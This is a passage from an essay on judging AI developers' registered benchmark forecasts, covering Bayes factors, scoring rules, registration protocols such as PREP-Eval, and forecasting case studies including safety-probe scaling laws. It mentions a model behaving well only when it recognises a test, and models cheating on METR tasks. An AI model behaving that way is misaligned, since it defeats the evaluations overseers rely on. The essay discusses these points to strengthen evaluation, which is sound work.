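| Any rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1% | 90 |
| Any rate from 0 to 20% is equally likely | 5% | 18 |
| Any rate from 0.5% to 10%, the range of comparable models, is equally likely | 10.5% | 8.6 |
| Any order of magnitude from 0.02% to 20% is equally likely | 7.4% | 12 |
| The new model will score about the same as the last one, which scored 2% | 80% | 1.1 |
| The new model will score about the same as the last one, which scored 6% | 2% | 45 |

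There is more than one reasonable way to represent ignorance as probabilities. Someone who thinks a rate between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10% is no better informed than someone who spreads their probability evenly over percentage points, but the two get different factors. For a safety claim, these differences matter less than the gap between the last two rows. If the previous model scored 2%, the developer could have made the same forecast by copying the old result, so the forecast's success is almost no evidence of deeper understanding, whereas if the previous model scored 6%, the developer predicted a large change and got its size right. A reader who sees only the forecast and the result can't tell these cases apart, so the developer should also publish the scores of earlier models.

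A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include. If another theory also gives a 90% probability to the range from 1.5% to 2.5%, a correct forecast doesn't favor the developer's theory over that one.

### Does it matter when the theory was written?

The Bayes factor doesn't depend on when a theory was written down. If a theory gives 90% to the observed range, it does so whether the developer wrote it a week before the test or a week after. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodation does, which is building the theory to fit a result that is already known. The view that prediction counts for more is called predictivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not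 predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support credited to prediction.

Colin Howson supported this side with the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that a certain fraction are black. The person then proposes that about the same fraction of all the tickets in the urn are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. A reported benchmark score is the same kind of inference, so it needs no prediction to back it up. Mayo agrees about cases like this. Her example is a class's average test score, which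 a teacher calculates from the students' scores and which could hardly fit them if it were wrong.

The dispute is about theories that go beyond the data used to build them. Suppose that before the test the developer's theory is only that the rate will fall within half a point of some number, without specifying the number. After measuring 2%, the developer chooses 2 and announces a theory that gives 90% probability to the range from 1.5% to 2.5%. The know-nothing rival gives that range about 5%, so the completed theory has a Bayes factor of 18 against it, just as it would if the developer had written it in advance. But the developer could have chosen about 20 different numbers, and had no reason before the test to prefer any of them. The version with a 2 in it therefore started with about one twentieth of the probability of the original theory, which cancels nearly all of the 18. The original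 theory also gives the observed range about 5%, so the test doesn't support it over the rival.

Howson argued that prediction only seems to have an advantage because some theories were more probable than others beforehand. The date of a prediction doesn't matter if the reader knows how many details the theory left open and when the developer filled them in, but readers seldom know this.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why it can matter when a prediction was made. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then recites the sequence and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so it is far more likely that this person has a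 reliable method, however improbable that seemed at first. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem equally believable about the last toss, because anyone can see the pattern. The timing mattered in Maher's version only because observers could not judge the theory by looking at it.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain why an accurate prediction can be a sign of a better theory. Real data contain random error. A theory overfits when it fits the data so closely that it captures this noise as well as the pattern, and it will then do badly on new data.

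Suppose the developer has harmful-reply rates for ten earlier models and wants to extrapolate to the next one. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the ten points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will also follow random ups and downs that will not recur. Hitchcock and Sober use a correction called the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

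score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers, so the penalty is 10 for the curve and 2 for the line. With natural logarithms, the curve scores better only if it makes the ten old results more than about 3,000 times as probable as the line does.

Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and uses it to predict the rest accurately. Annie builds hers from all of the data. If a reader can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference that Penny made a prediction and Annie didn't. If the reader knows neither the theories nor how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to do better than Annie's in future, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the data Penny had not used. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation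 is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting, and they don't say how often that happens in real science.

This modest position is often called weak predictivism, and even some opponents of predictivism accept it or something close to it. It is less clear whether scientists have actually given extra weight to predictions. The historian Stephen Brush studied several episodes, including the reception of the 1919 eclipse results, and found that whether a result was new made little difference. He thought it did matter for Mendeleev's periodic table, but others dispute this.

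The date of an AI developer's prediction is often informative because outsiders usually can't inspect the reasoning behind the company's claim to understand its model, let alone count the adjustable numbers in that reasoning. A company that published its whole forecasting method and the data it used would have less need to prove that it made the forecast before seeing the result.

### What registration adds

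If only the fit between theory and data matters, registering a forecast adds no support in itself, but it does reliably record what the theory was. Without that record, the reader doesn't know whether the developer's range was 1.5% to 2.5% or 0 to 10%, and so can't tell whether the result supports the theory by a factor of 18 or a factor of 2. The record also shows that the developer didn't fill in the theory's details after seeing the results.

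On Hitchcock and Sober's view, registration shows that the forecast did not use the result, which makes overfitting a less likely explanation of its accuracy. For Mayo, registration helps to show that the forecast could have failed. She gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. Among so many pairs, some were almost certain to show a strong relationship by chance, so picking out the strong ones afterwards tested nothing. A developer could do much the same by privately registering 20 forecasts that together cover every rate from 0 to 20%, then publishing only the one that came true. Registration prevents this only if outsiders can see every forecast the developer filed.

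Some predictions are outcome-blinded, like the ones OpenAI revised after GPT-5.4 was already in use. Many philosophers think a result can count as a successful prediction even if it already existed, as long as nobody used it to build the theory. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but he is said not to have used it to construct his theory, so it could still count. By this standard, a properly blinded forecast is as good as one made before the event, though harder to verify.

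People seem to care whether a claimed prediction was really made before the result was known. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she had already collected. Most people would call this dishonest and trust her results less, which makes sense only if a real prediction would have given more support.

However, someone who has publicly committed to a forecast has a motive to make the data agree with it. Someone who builds a theory afterwards can take the data as they are, so Finnur Dellsén has argued that data used in this way are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated. Manipulation is a risk when a developer runs and grades its own benchmark. A registered analysis plan with a named grader reduces this risk, and an outside tester would reduce it further.

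### A theory of the model is not a finding of safety

These Bayes factors compare one theory of the model with another, so they don't give the probability that the model is safe. A correct forecast of 14.5% to 15.5% would give the same factor of 18 against the same rival theory. Even when the predicted rate is low, a correct forecast may support only the theory that the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

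Salmon distinguishes predictions made to test a hypothesis from predictions needed to choose an action. A benchmark forecast tests a hypothesis about the model. It can guide a decision to release the model only if that hypothesis also covers how the model behaves in use.

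## What makes a prediction informative?

A correct forecast is good evidence of understanding only if it would have been hard to get right without that understanding. How hard it was depends on the forecast itself, how the developer measured the result, and what the forecaster could see or change beforehand. Seven conditions cover these points, and a forecast that fails even one can come true while providing very little evidence of understanding.

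### A narrow range

Suppose comparable models have scored from 40 to 90 out of 100 on a benchmark, and a developer gives a range that it is 90% confident will contain its new model's score. A range of 40 to 90 is uninformative because it rules out none of the plausible results, while a range of 60 to 66 covers just 12% of them.

Forecasts of direction usually fail this condition too. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang described to three frontier models an invented world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, then had them predict what would happen in new situations. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, typically because the model had reverted to ordinary physics. If Zhang had checked only the direction, the models would have seemed to understand the world perfectly.

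### Grading a forecast

The simplest way to grade forecasts is to count how many came true, but this rewards forecasters for giving ranges so wide that they can't miss. A proper scoring rule avoids the problem. Under such a rule, forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they truly believe. One proper rule for ranges is the interval score:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

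Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to results outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point by which the result misses the range adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. If the model gets 64, ranges of 60 to 66 and 40 to 90 both contain the result, so they score their widths, 6 and 50. If the model gets 70, the narrow range misses by four points and scores 6 + 20 × 4 = 86.

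This rule encourages honesty. Suppose the forecaster considers raising the top of the range by one point. This always adds 1 to the score and subtracts about 20 if the result is above the range, so it is worth doing only if the chance of such a result is more than one in 20. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance of a result beyond each end, which makes it an honest 90% range.

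A narrow range that misses the result can score worse on a single test than a wide range that contains it, but a forecaster who gives narrow ranges can miss sometimes and still score better over many tests. For example, ranges six points wide will score better than ranges 50 points wide that never miss, as long as the results fall outside the narrow ranges by less than 2.2 points on average, counting each hit as zero.

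The log score suits forecasters who give a probability for each possible result:

log score = −ln P(what happened)

A lower log score is also better, though some writers leave out the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. The table compares the two rules. Its log scores are for a forecaster who spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the whole numbers in the range and 10% evenly over the other whole numbers from 0 to 100.

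| 90% range | Result | Interval score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 66 | 64 | 6 | 2.05 |
| 40 to 90 | 64 | 50 | 4.04 |
| 60 to 66 | 70 | 86 | 6.85 |

Both rules rank these forecasts in the same order, but they treat large misses differently. If the model had scored 10 instead of 70, the interval score for the range of 60 to 66 would have risen to 1,006, while the log score would have stayed at 6.85 because the forecaster gave 10 and 70 the same probability.

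The log score also discourages both overconfidence and underconfidence. A forecaster who believes that an event is 90% likely can expect an average score, where lower is better, of 0.33 by saying 90%, 0.47 by saying 99%, and 0.44 by saying 70%. Anyone who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between their forecasts. OpenAI graded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a related score based on likelihood.

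### Calibration and precision

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and precise if its ranges are narrow. It can be one without being the other. A developer could give 90% ranges of 0 to 100 on nine benchmarks and 0 to 1 on a tenth, and it would almost certainly get nine out of ten right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but it could make them without knowing anything, and readers couldn't make them useful by adjusting them. Another developer might give ranges three points wide that contain only half of the results. Its forecasts are precise but overconfident, and readers who know its record can correct for this by widening the ranges.

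Checking calibration takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated developer has a 74% chance of getting at least nine out of ten 90% ranges right, but a developer whose 90% ranges contain the result only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of doing so. Ten forecasts about one model are even less informative, since they are seldom independent.

### Better than a baseline forecast

A baseline forecast is one that takes no understanding of the model, such as "the same as the last model" or a continuation of the recent trend. Suppose a developer's last four models scored 46, 51, 55 and 60. The developer forecasts 60 to 66 for the next model, which scores 64, so the forecast has an interval score of 6. This is better than the baseline "the same as last time, give or take five points", a range of 55 to 65 with an interval score of 10. But the models' scores had been rising by almost five points each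 time, and extending that trend could have given a forecast of 62 to 68, which also has an interval score of 6. The developer's experts may understand the model very well, but this forecast is no evidence that they do.

The comparison is more informative when the developer's forecast differs from the trend forecast. Suppose the developer had changed its training data, forecast a fall to between 50 and 56, and then measured 53. Its forecast would again score 6, while the trend forecast would score 186.

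To avoid choosing a weak rival afterwards, the developer should register the baseline together with its own forecast, and preferably register several.

### A case unlike those already seen

A result is easy to predict when the new case is nearly the same as an old one. A developer could test a model on a random half of a 5,000-prompt benchmark, find that it gives harmful replies to 2% of the prompts, and then forecast the rate on the other half. If the prompts behave like independent trials, the two rates will differ by less than about 0.8 percentage points 95% of the time. This holds for any kind of model, so the developer needs to understand only sampling to make the forecast.

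Less similar cases can turn out very differently. In the easiest of Zhang's invented worlds, pushing an object gives it a steady speed instead of making it accelerate. The models made 45 numerical predictions about this world, and none had the right direction but the wrong size. If the predictions were independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 6.4%. In the shrinking world, the same models made such errors 38% of the time, so a forecast based on the easiest world would have been far too low.

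Developers can most easily predict how a model will behave on further prompts from the same benchmark. It is harder to predict results on a different benchmark for the same behaviour, or for a model trained in a new way. Behaviour in real use may be harder still to predict. A correct prediction in one of the harder cases is better evidence that the developer understands the model. It is also more relevant to safety, since users will put the model in situations that nobody tested.

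### A frozen measurement

A developer that can choose how to measure a result after seeing it can often make a forecast come true. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the first harness, called Standard, carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep as it plays. The second, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. A forecast that gave a 90% chance of a score between 60% and 66% would have an interval score of 6 with the Standard harness and 684 with the Provider Adapter.

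The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The technology news site also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

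OpenAI gave its reasons for changing the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra came out. The company says GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Scores tripled once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Either harness may be reasonable for some purpose, so a forecaster has to name one in advance or predict a separate score for each.

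How evaluators count cheating can matter just as much. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A forecast of 50 to 100 hours would have been too high on the first estimate, correct on the second and too low on the third.

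A developer also needs to choose the grader in advance. Zhang had two language models, Claude and GPT, judge every answer separately, and a human auditor reviewed the cases where they disagreed. The auditor sided with GPT in 14 of 17 disputed cases in a world based on Aristotle's physics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 in the world of steady speeds. A tester who chose a single judge after reading the verdicts could have changed many of the results. Zhang had chosen both judges beforehand and set a rule that disagreement on more than 25% of answers would trigger the audit, a limit that all three worlds exceeded.

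When a measurement fixed in advance turns out to be faulty, the developer can publish the result under the original rules next to the corrected one, so readers can judge whether the correction was fair or merely convenient for the developer.

### No chance to run the test first

A developer that has already seen a score can "forecast" it perfectly. It can also forecast the score closely without testing the final model, by running the benchmark on a snapshot saved the day before training ended and predicting the same score for the finished model. In that case, it is mostly reporting a result it already has.

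*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, points out that registering a prediction protects ordinary experiments because the data do not exist yet, whereas a researcher can query a released language model as often as they like before registering. One solution is to make the prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. Another is for an outside tester to keep the benchmark secret until the prediction is registered.

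### No power to steer the result

Suppose a developer forecasts a harmful-reply rate of 2% and then trains the model until its rate on similar prompts is 2%. The forecast will probably come true, but only because the developer trained the model to match it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can likewise predict the room's temperature without knowing much about heating. The developer has shown some useful control over the model, but not that it could have predicted the rate without training towards it. A developer can also steer the result by choosing which snapshot to release.

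This condition is hard to meet together with the previous one. A developer that registers its forecast before training cannot have run the test on the finished model, but it can still steer the result. If it registers after training, it can no longer steer the result, but it could already have run the test in secret. The best time to register is therefore after training ends and before anyone runs the test. The developer could prove this order by publishing a digital fingerprint of the finished model with its forecast and letting an outsider run the test.

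### Every registered prediction reported

A correct forecast isn't informative if the developer registered 20 forecasts covering every plausible rate and published only the correct one. Readers need the full list, including forecasts for cancelled tests, because a developer might cancel a test when it expects a bad result.

Registries can enforce some of this. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates of earlier submissions. Another registry, the Open Science Framework, requires registrations to become public after an embargo. Neither measure would catch a developer that spread its forecasts over several registries or kept some in private files.

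### PREP-Eval: registering a plan

Three registration designs published in 2026 each secure some of these conditions. The most general is PREP-Eval, in which Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. The team sets its goals and decides what would count as success, including how much uncertainty it will accept in the result.
2. It chooses its tests, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis.
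3. It writes a project plan and submits this, together with its decisions so far, to a time-stamped repository.
4. It runs pilot tests, records any changes they lead to, and collects the full data.
5. It carries out the planned analysis and looks into unusual results.
6. It draws conclusions and files a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan.

The team can go back to an earlier phase at any time, so the measurement is not strictly fixed, and readers have to judge whether a change was innocent. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages people from registering a study they have already finished, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that would then be impossible to make. They also suggest that developers specify in advance which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will save for the final model.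 This would limit how much a developer could influence the final result.

PREP-Eval allows teams to register privately, so outsiders might never learn of an evaluation that went badly. Its task list for the registration step doesn't include predicting a score. A team could easily add a prediction, but without one there is no forecast to compare with a baseline.

Carro and colleagues say the protocol is a poor fit for very short timelines and for routine evaluations with settled methods. They consider it most valuable when the results will serve as evidence in audits or other high-stakes decisions. The protocol can be both valuable and a poor fit for tests before a model's release, because the stakes are high and the developer may be in a hurry.

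### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired finding. It has four steps:

1. The researcher settles the whole procedure using current models.
2. The researcher registers it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
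4. The researcher runs the registered procedure on that model.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. The registration also specifies the prompts, the settings, what counts as a valid answer, and when to drop a model that gives too many invalid answers.

To test the protocol, the researchers used two questions with known answers. In one, models identified which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. In the other, models said which day in each of 100 pairs of daily food diaries had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model. They counted a false finding whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked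 the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

Across 20 models, 17 of the 23 false findings about reviews disappeared when the researchers applied the same settings to the next model released, as did 32 of the 44 about diaries. Fourteen of the models came out before the registration and six after it. The main registered test was on the first of those six, Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced false findings on the model released just before registration, and six of them did not produce any on Grok 4.20.

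The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false findings when the researchers simulated a cheat who picked the most promising settings. It blocked at least half when they looked at one company's models at a time, though some of those samples were small. When they built real effects into the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

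These results look less striking when compared with a baseline. In the review task, only 23 of 197 valid combinations of model and settings produced a false finding, so someone who always predicted "no false finding" would have been right 88% of the time. Settings that produced a false finding on one model did so on the next model 26% of the time, more than twice the overall rate of 12%, so their effect does carry over between models to some extent. In the diary task, some of the false findings may have been chance fluctuations that would have disappeared anyway. A conventional significance test would have required a rate of 59%, which only two of the 44 reached. The main registered result, six out of seven, has a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 97%.

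None of this defeats the protocol's purpose, which is to stop researchers from searching for the settings that work. Four of the six later models still gave a false finding under at least one combination of settings, so a researcher free to search could have found one.

The seven combinations in the main test come from GPT-5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before. This small discrepancy didn't make the result look better. If the researchers had used GPT-5.3 Chat, the most recent model on the list, all five of its false findings would have disappeared on Grok 4.20.

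This design makes it very hard to run the test in advance. It also gives an outside researcher no control over the new model, which a developer forecasting its own next model would have. The researchers describe registering thresholds and procedures but mention no predicted success rate, so the study tested a claim about the protocol without making a numerical prediction beforehand.

### Locking the prediction file

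Zhang's physics test relies on software to prevent changes. The procedure for each invented world was as follows:

1. Before collecting any data for the results, Zhang put the predictions, criteria and prompts in a single file, along with the scripts for judging answers.
2. Zhang computed a SHA-256 hash of the file, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint because changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The hash went into the file's header, and a tag marked that version in the project's public repository.
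3. An automatic check recomputed the hash whenever anyone submitted a change, and rejected the change if the two hashes differed.
4. During the test, the software confirmed that each company had supplied the exact version of the model that Zhang had specified, and stopped if it had not.
5. If Zhang found a flaw afterwards, a new version got its own hash and tag, and any results based on it had to mention the change.

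Each of the three models made five attempts at each world. To pass, a model had to work out the world's rules from descriptions of everyday events, restate them precisely and apply them to new situations. In two of the worlds it also had to organise the rules well. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the world of steady speeds, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none in the shrinking world.

One of the locked predictions failed. Zhang had expected the most common mistake in the shrinking world to be assuming that some hidden quantity, such as energy, was draining away. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage involved this mistake. The most common mistake, in four of the eight, was not realising that everything shrinks at the same rate. Without the locked file, Zhang could have left out or reworded the failed prediction, and readers would have had no way to tell.

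A hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash became public, but not when the author wrote the file. The owner of a repository can also rewrite its history, so having an independent registry hold the hash from the beginning would be safer.

Neither a date stamp nor a lock shows what the author already knew. Zhang's main results for two of the three worlds come from a second registration, made after an initial round of testing. For the new version, Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and more attempts passed as a result. Zhang locked the second file properly and lists both versions in an appendix, but the models had already been tested once on the same two worlds.

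## How accurately have benchmark scores been predicted?

Forecasters have had some success predicting models' scores on tests of ability. These forecasts matter for safety because a developer that expects its next model to be good at hacking can prepare safeguards before the model exists. The methods differ mainly in the information they require, which ranges from the results of smaller models to just a description of the benchmark.

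### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI registered a forecast of its results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The forecast used only information available before training began. It relied on smaller models that had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. OpenAI had found that the results of these models roughly followed a curve:

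average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. In an invented example, the average is 3.2 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute and 1.6 for a model with a thousandth. Each thousandfold increase in compute halves the average, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 0.8. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to typical pass rates of about 4%, 20% and 45%.

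OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because its method requires an estimate of every model's pass rate on every problem, and a small model may fail a hard problem too consistently for anyone to estimate the rate. It sorted the other problems into six groups by difficulty and made a forecast for each group. A graph for the third-easiest group shows that the forecast very closely matched GPT-4's result. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

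Omitting the hardest problems would be more serious in a safety forecast, because the method can't predict whether the next model will do a dangerous task that no earlier model can do. The report also doesn't give a margin of error for the forecasts, figures for the five groups missing from the graph, or the place where OpenAI registered its predictions, so outsiders can't grade them.

Part of the success came from engineering. A model as large as GPT-4 is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI had developed training methods that work much the same way at every scale. These methods also helped it predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Loss is convenient to predict because it is less noisy than most test scores, but it doesn't show what a model can do.

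OpenAI said it would "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped others would do the same. It is unclear whether OpenAI did so. Its best-documented registered forecasts since then, for GPT-5.4, were about harmful behaviour rather than ability, and OpenAI did not make them before training.

### Predicting one score from others

Few outsiders can train a series of smaller models, but anyone can use the results of public ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks. They used the same statistical technique that Ren and colleagues used to calculate their capability score, but kept three numbers per model instead of one. The first number measures general ability, and the other two roughly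 represent reasoning and programming. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and all three together for about 97%.

To predict the score on a new task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = h / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability numbers. The other letters are constants fitted to weaker models, and h, the highest possible score, was usually 1. The S shape is useful for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A graph of dozens of models often shows a steep but smooth rise in scores, where a graph of only five can seem to show a jump from near zero to near 100%.

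In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves and promised to check them against future models after four months. They then tested the curves on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models at the time. They report accurate forecasts on four tasks that other researchers had called examples of abilities that appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. They call the forecasts for school mathematics problems reasonable, though "a bit off" when models answered without first working through the steps.

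The researchers published the curves before any of the newer models came out, so this was a real test. The curves also predicted scores better than simpler ones based on training compute alone. But the researchers did not say in advance how large an error would count as a failure, so "reasonable" is their judgement after seeing the results.

The method's predictions are also easier to make than OpenAI's, because they are made after training and infer one score from the new model's scores on several standard benchmarks. The method works less well for skills that those benchmarks don't cover. When Ruan and colleagues tried to predict how well models would transcribe words into a phonetic alphabet, the curve got the general rise right but did not match the results closely, and they suspect the lack of coverage was the reason. The same problem could affect forecasts of a dangerous skill that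 has little to do with the standard benchmarks.

### Forecasting AI agents a year ahead

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted in February 2025 how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. All they knew about the future models was their release dates. They first fitted a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, from its release date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score on each benchmark from this rating. When they tested the method on past results from 38 models, its typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points.

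They made separate forecasts for agents in a simple harness, with little more than a command line and a file editor, and for agents in the best public harness. The choice of harness already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best public harness |
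|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.73, where 1 is expert level | None |

The forecast of 87% was fairly good. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified according to Anthropic, and this was among the best results published by January. The forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error. Assuming no progress beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2% would have given a forecast almost 19 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

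Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the error. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* on an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. The forecasters had assumed that the highest possible score was 100%. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise scores.

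The other forecasts are harder to grade. Checking the figures for the simple harness would require running it on the best models of January 2026. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to check because the researchers used scores supplied by METR and did not know the details of METR's harness.

Some of their longer-range forecasts were too vague to be risky. They expected agents to reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. By contrast, their interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best harness was about two years wide, from October 2025 to September 2027.

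### Forecasting from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could predict scores using only a description of the benchmark. They collected 2,290 results from the research literature, mostly for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and described each experiment without naming the dataset or giving any results. GPT-5 read each description and predicted a score from 0 to 100.

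GPT-5's average error was 14.6 points on 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. The researchers also asked six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, to predict 20 scores each. On these 140 results, the experts' average error was 19.6 points and GPT-5's was 13.6. The experts were not trained forecasters, and seven people are too few to show how well experts in general would do.

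GPT-5 might already have had access to some answers, because later papers often copy results from earlier ones. Web search made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so Park and colleagues replaced GPT-5's search tool with one that excluded those papers. They also had it predict 79 results from papers released in September 2025, before search engines had indexed them. Its average error on these was 15.0 points, or 14.0 with web search, so prior access to the answers probably doesn't explain its success.

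An error of 14.6 points is still large for a safety forecast. If the errors followed a bell curve, a range would have to be about 60 points wide to contain the reported score 90% of the time. GPT-5's average error was 9.9 points on its most confident predictions, but 15.8 points on the 63 results from safety benchmarks. Such forecasts could help a researcher decide whether a planned benchmark will be too easy, but they are too imprecise to show whether a developer understands a particular model.

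### Forecasting how well a safety monitor will work

Developers can also forecast how well their safeguards will perform. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags problems such as harmful requests. Each new model needs its own probe, and developers usually have to train the probe to find out how well it works. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic, Wu and Wei (2026) tried to predict a probe's performance from the size of the model and the number of labelled examples used to train the probe.

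They built six datasets of closely matched pairs. In one pair, for example, a request for help printing passable twenty-pound notes differs from its harmless twin only in that the twin asks about stage money. They defined a probe's error as the probability that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and guessing gives 0.5. They then trained probes on 20 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With plenty of labelled examples, the error followed a power law:

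E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For one type of probe, judging whether statements were true on the Qwen2.5 family of models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. With fewer examples, the error was higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labelled examples, and B was 3,400 for these probes. With no examples, the formula gives an error of 0.5, the same as guessing. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it gives about 0.144 with 10,000 examples and 0.098 with a million.

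To test the formulas, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error, recording the prediction before measuring the error. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Accuracy improved with more data. In the Qwen2.5 family, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the formulas were fitted to three models, and 10 of 12 were when they were fitted to six.

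Wu and Wei made a particularly accurate prediction when they compared a simple probe with a more complex one that needs more examples to do well. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they predicted that the complex probe would overtake the simple one at 9,300 examples, and it did at 9,100.

These forecasts are useful for planning a monitor, but they don't predict how the monitored model will behave. A developer could know exactly how well its probe will detect harmful requests without knowing how often the model would comply with them.

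### Why totals are easier to predict than single tasks
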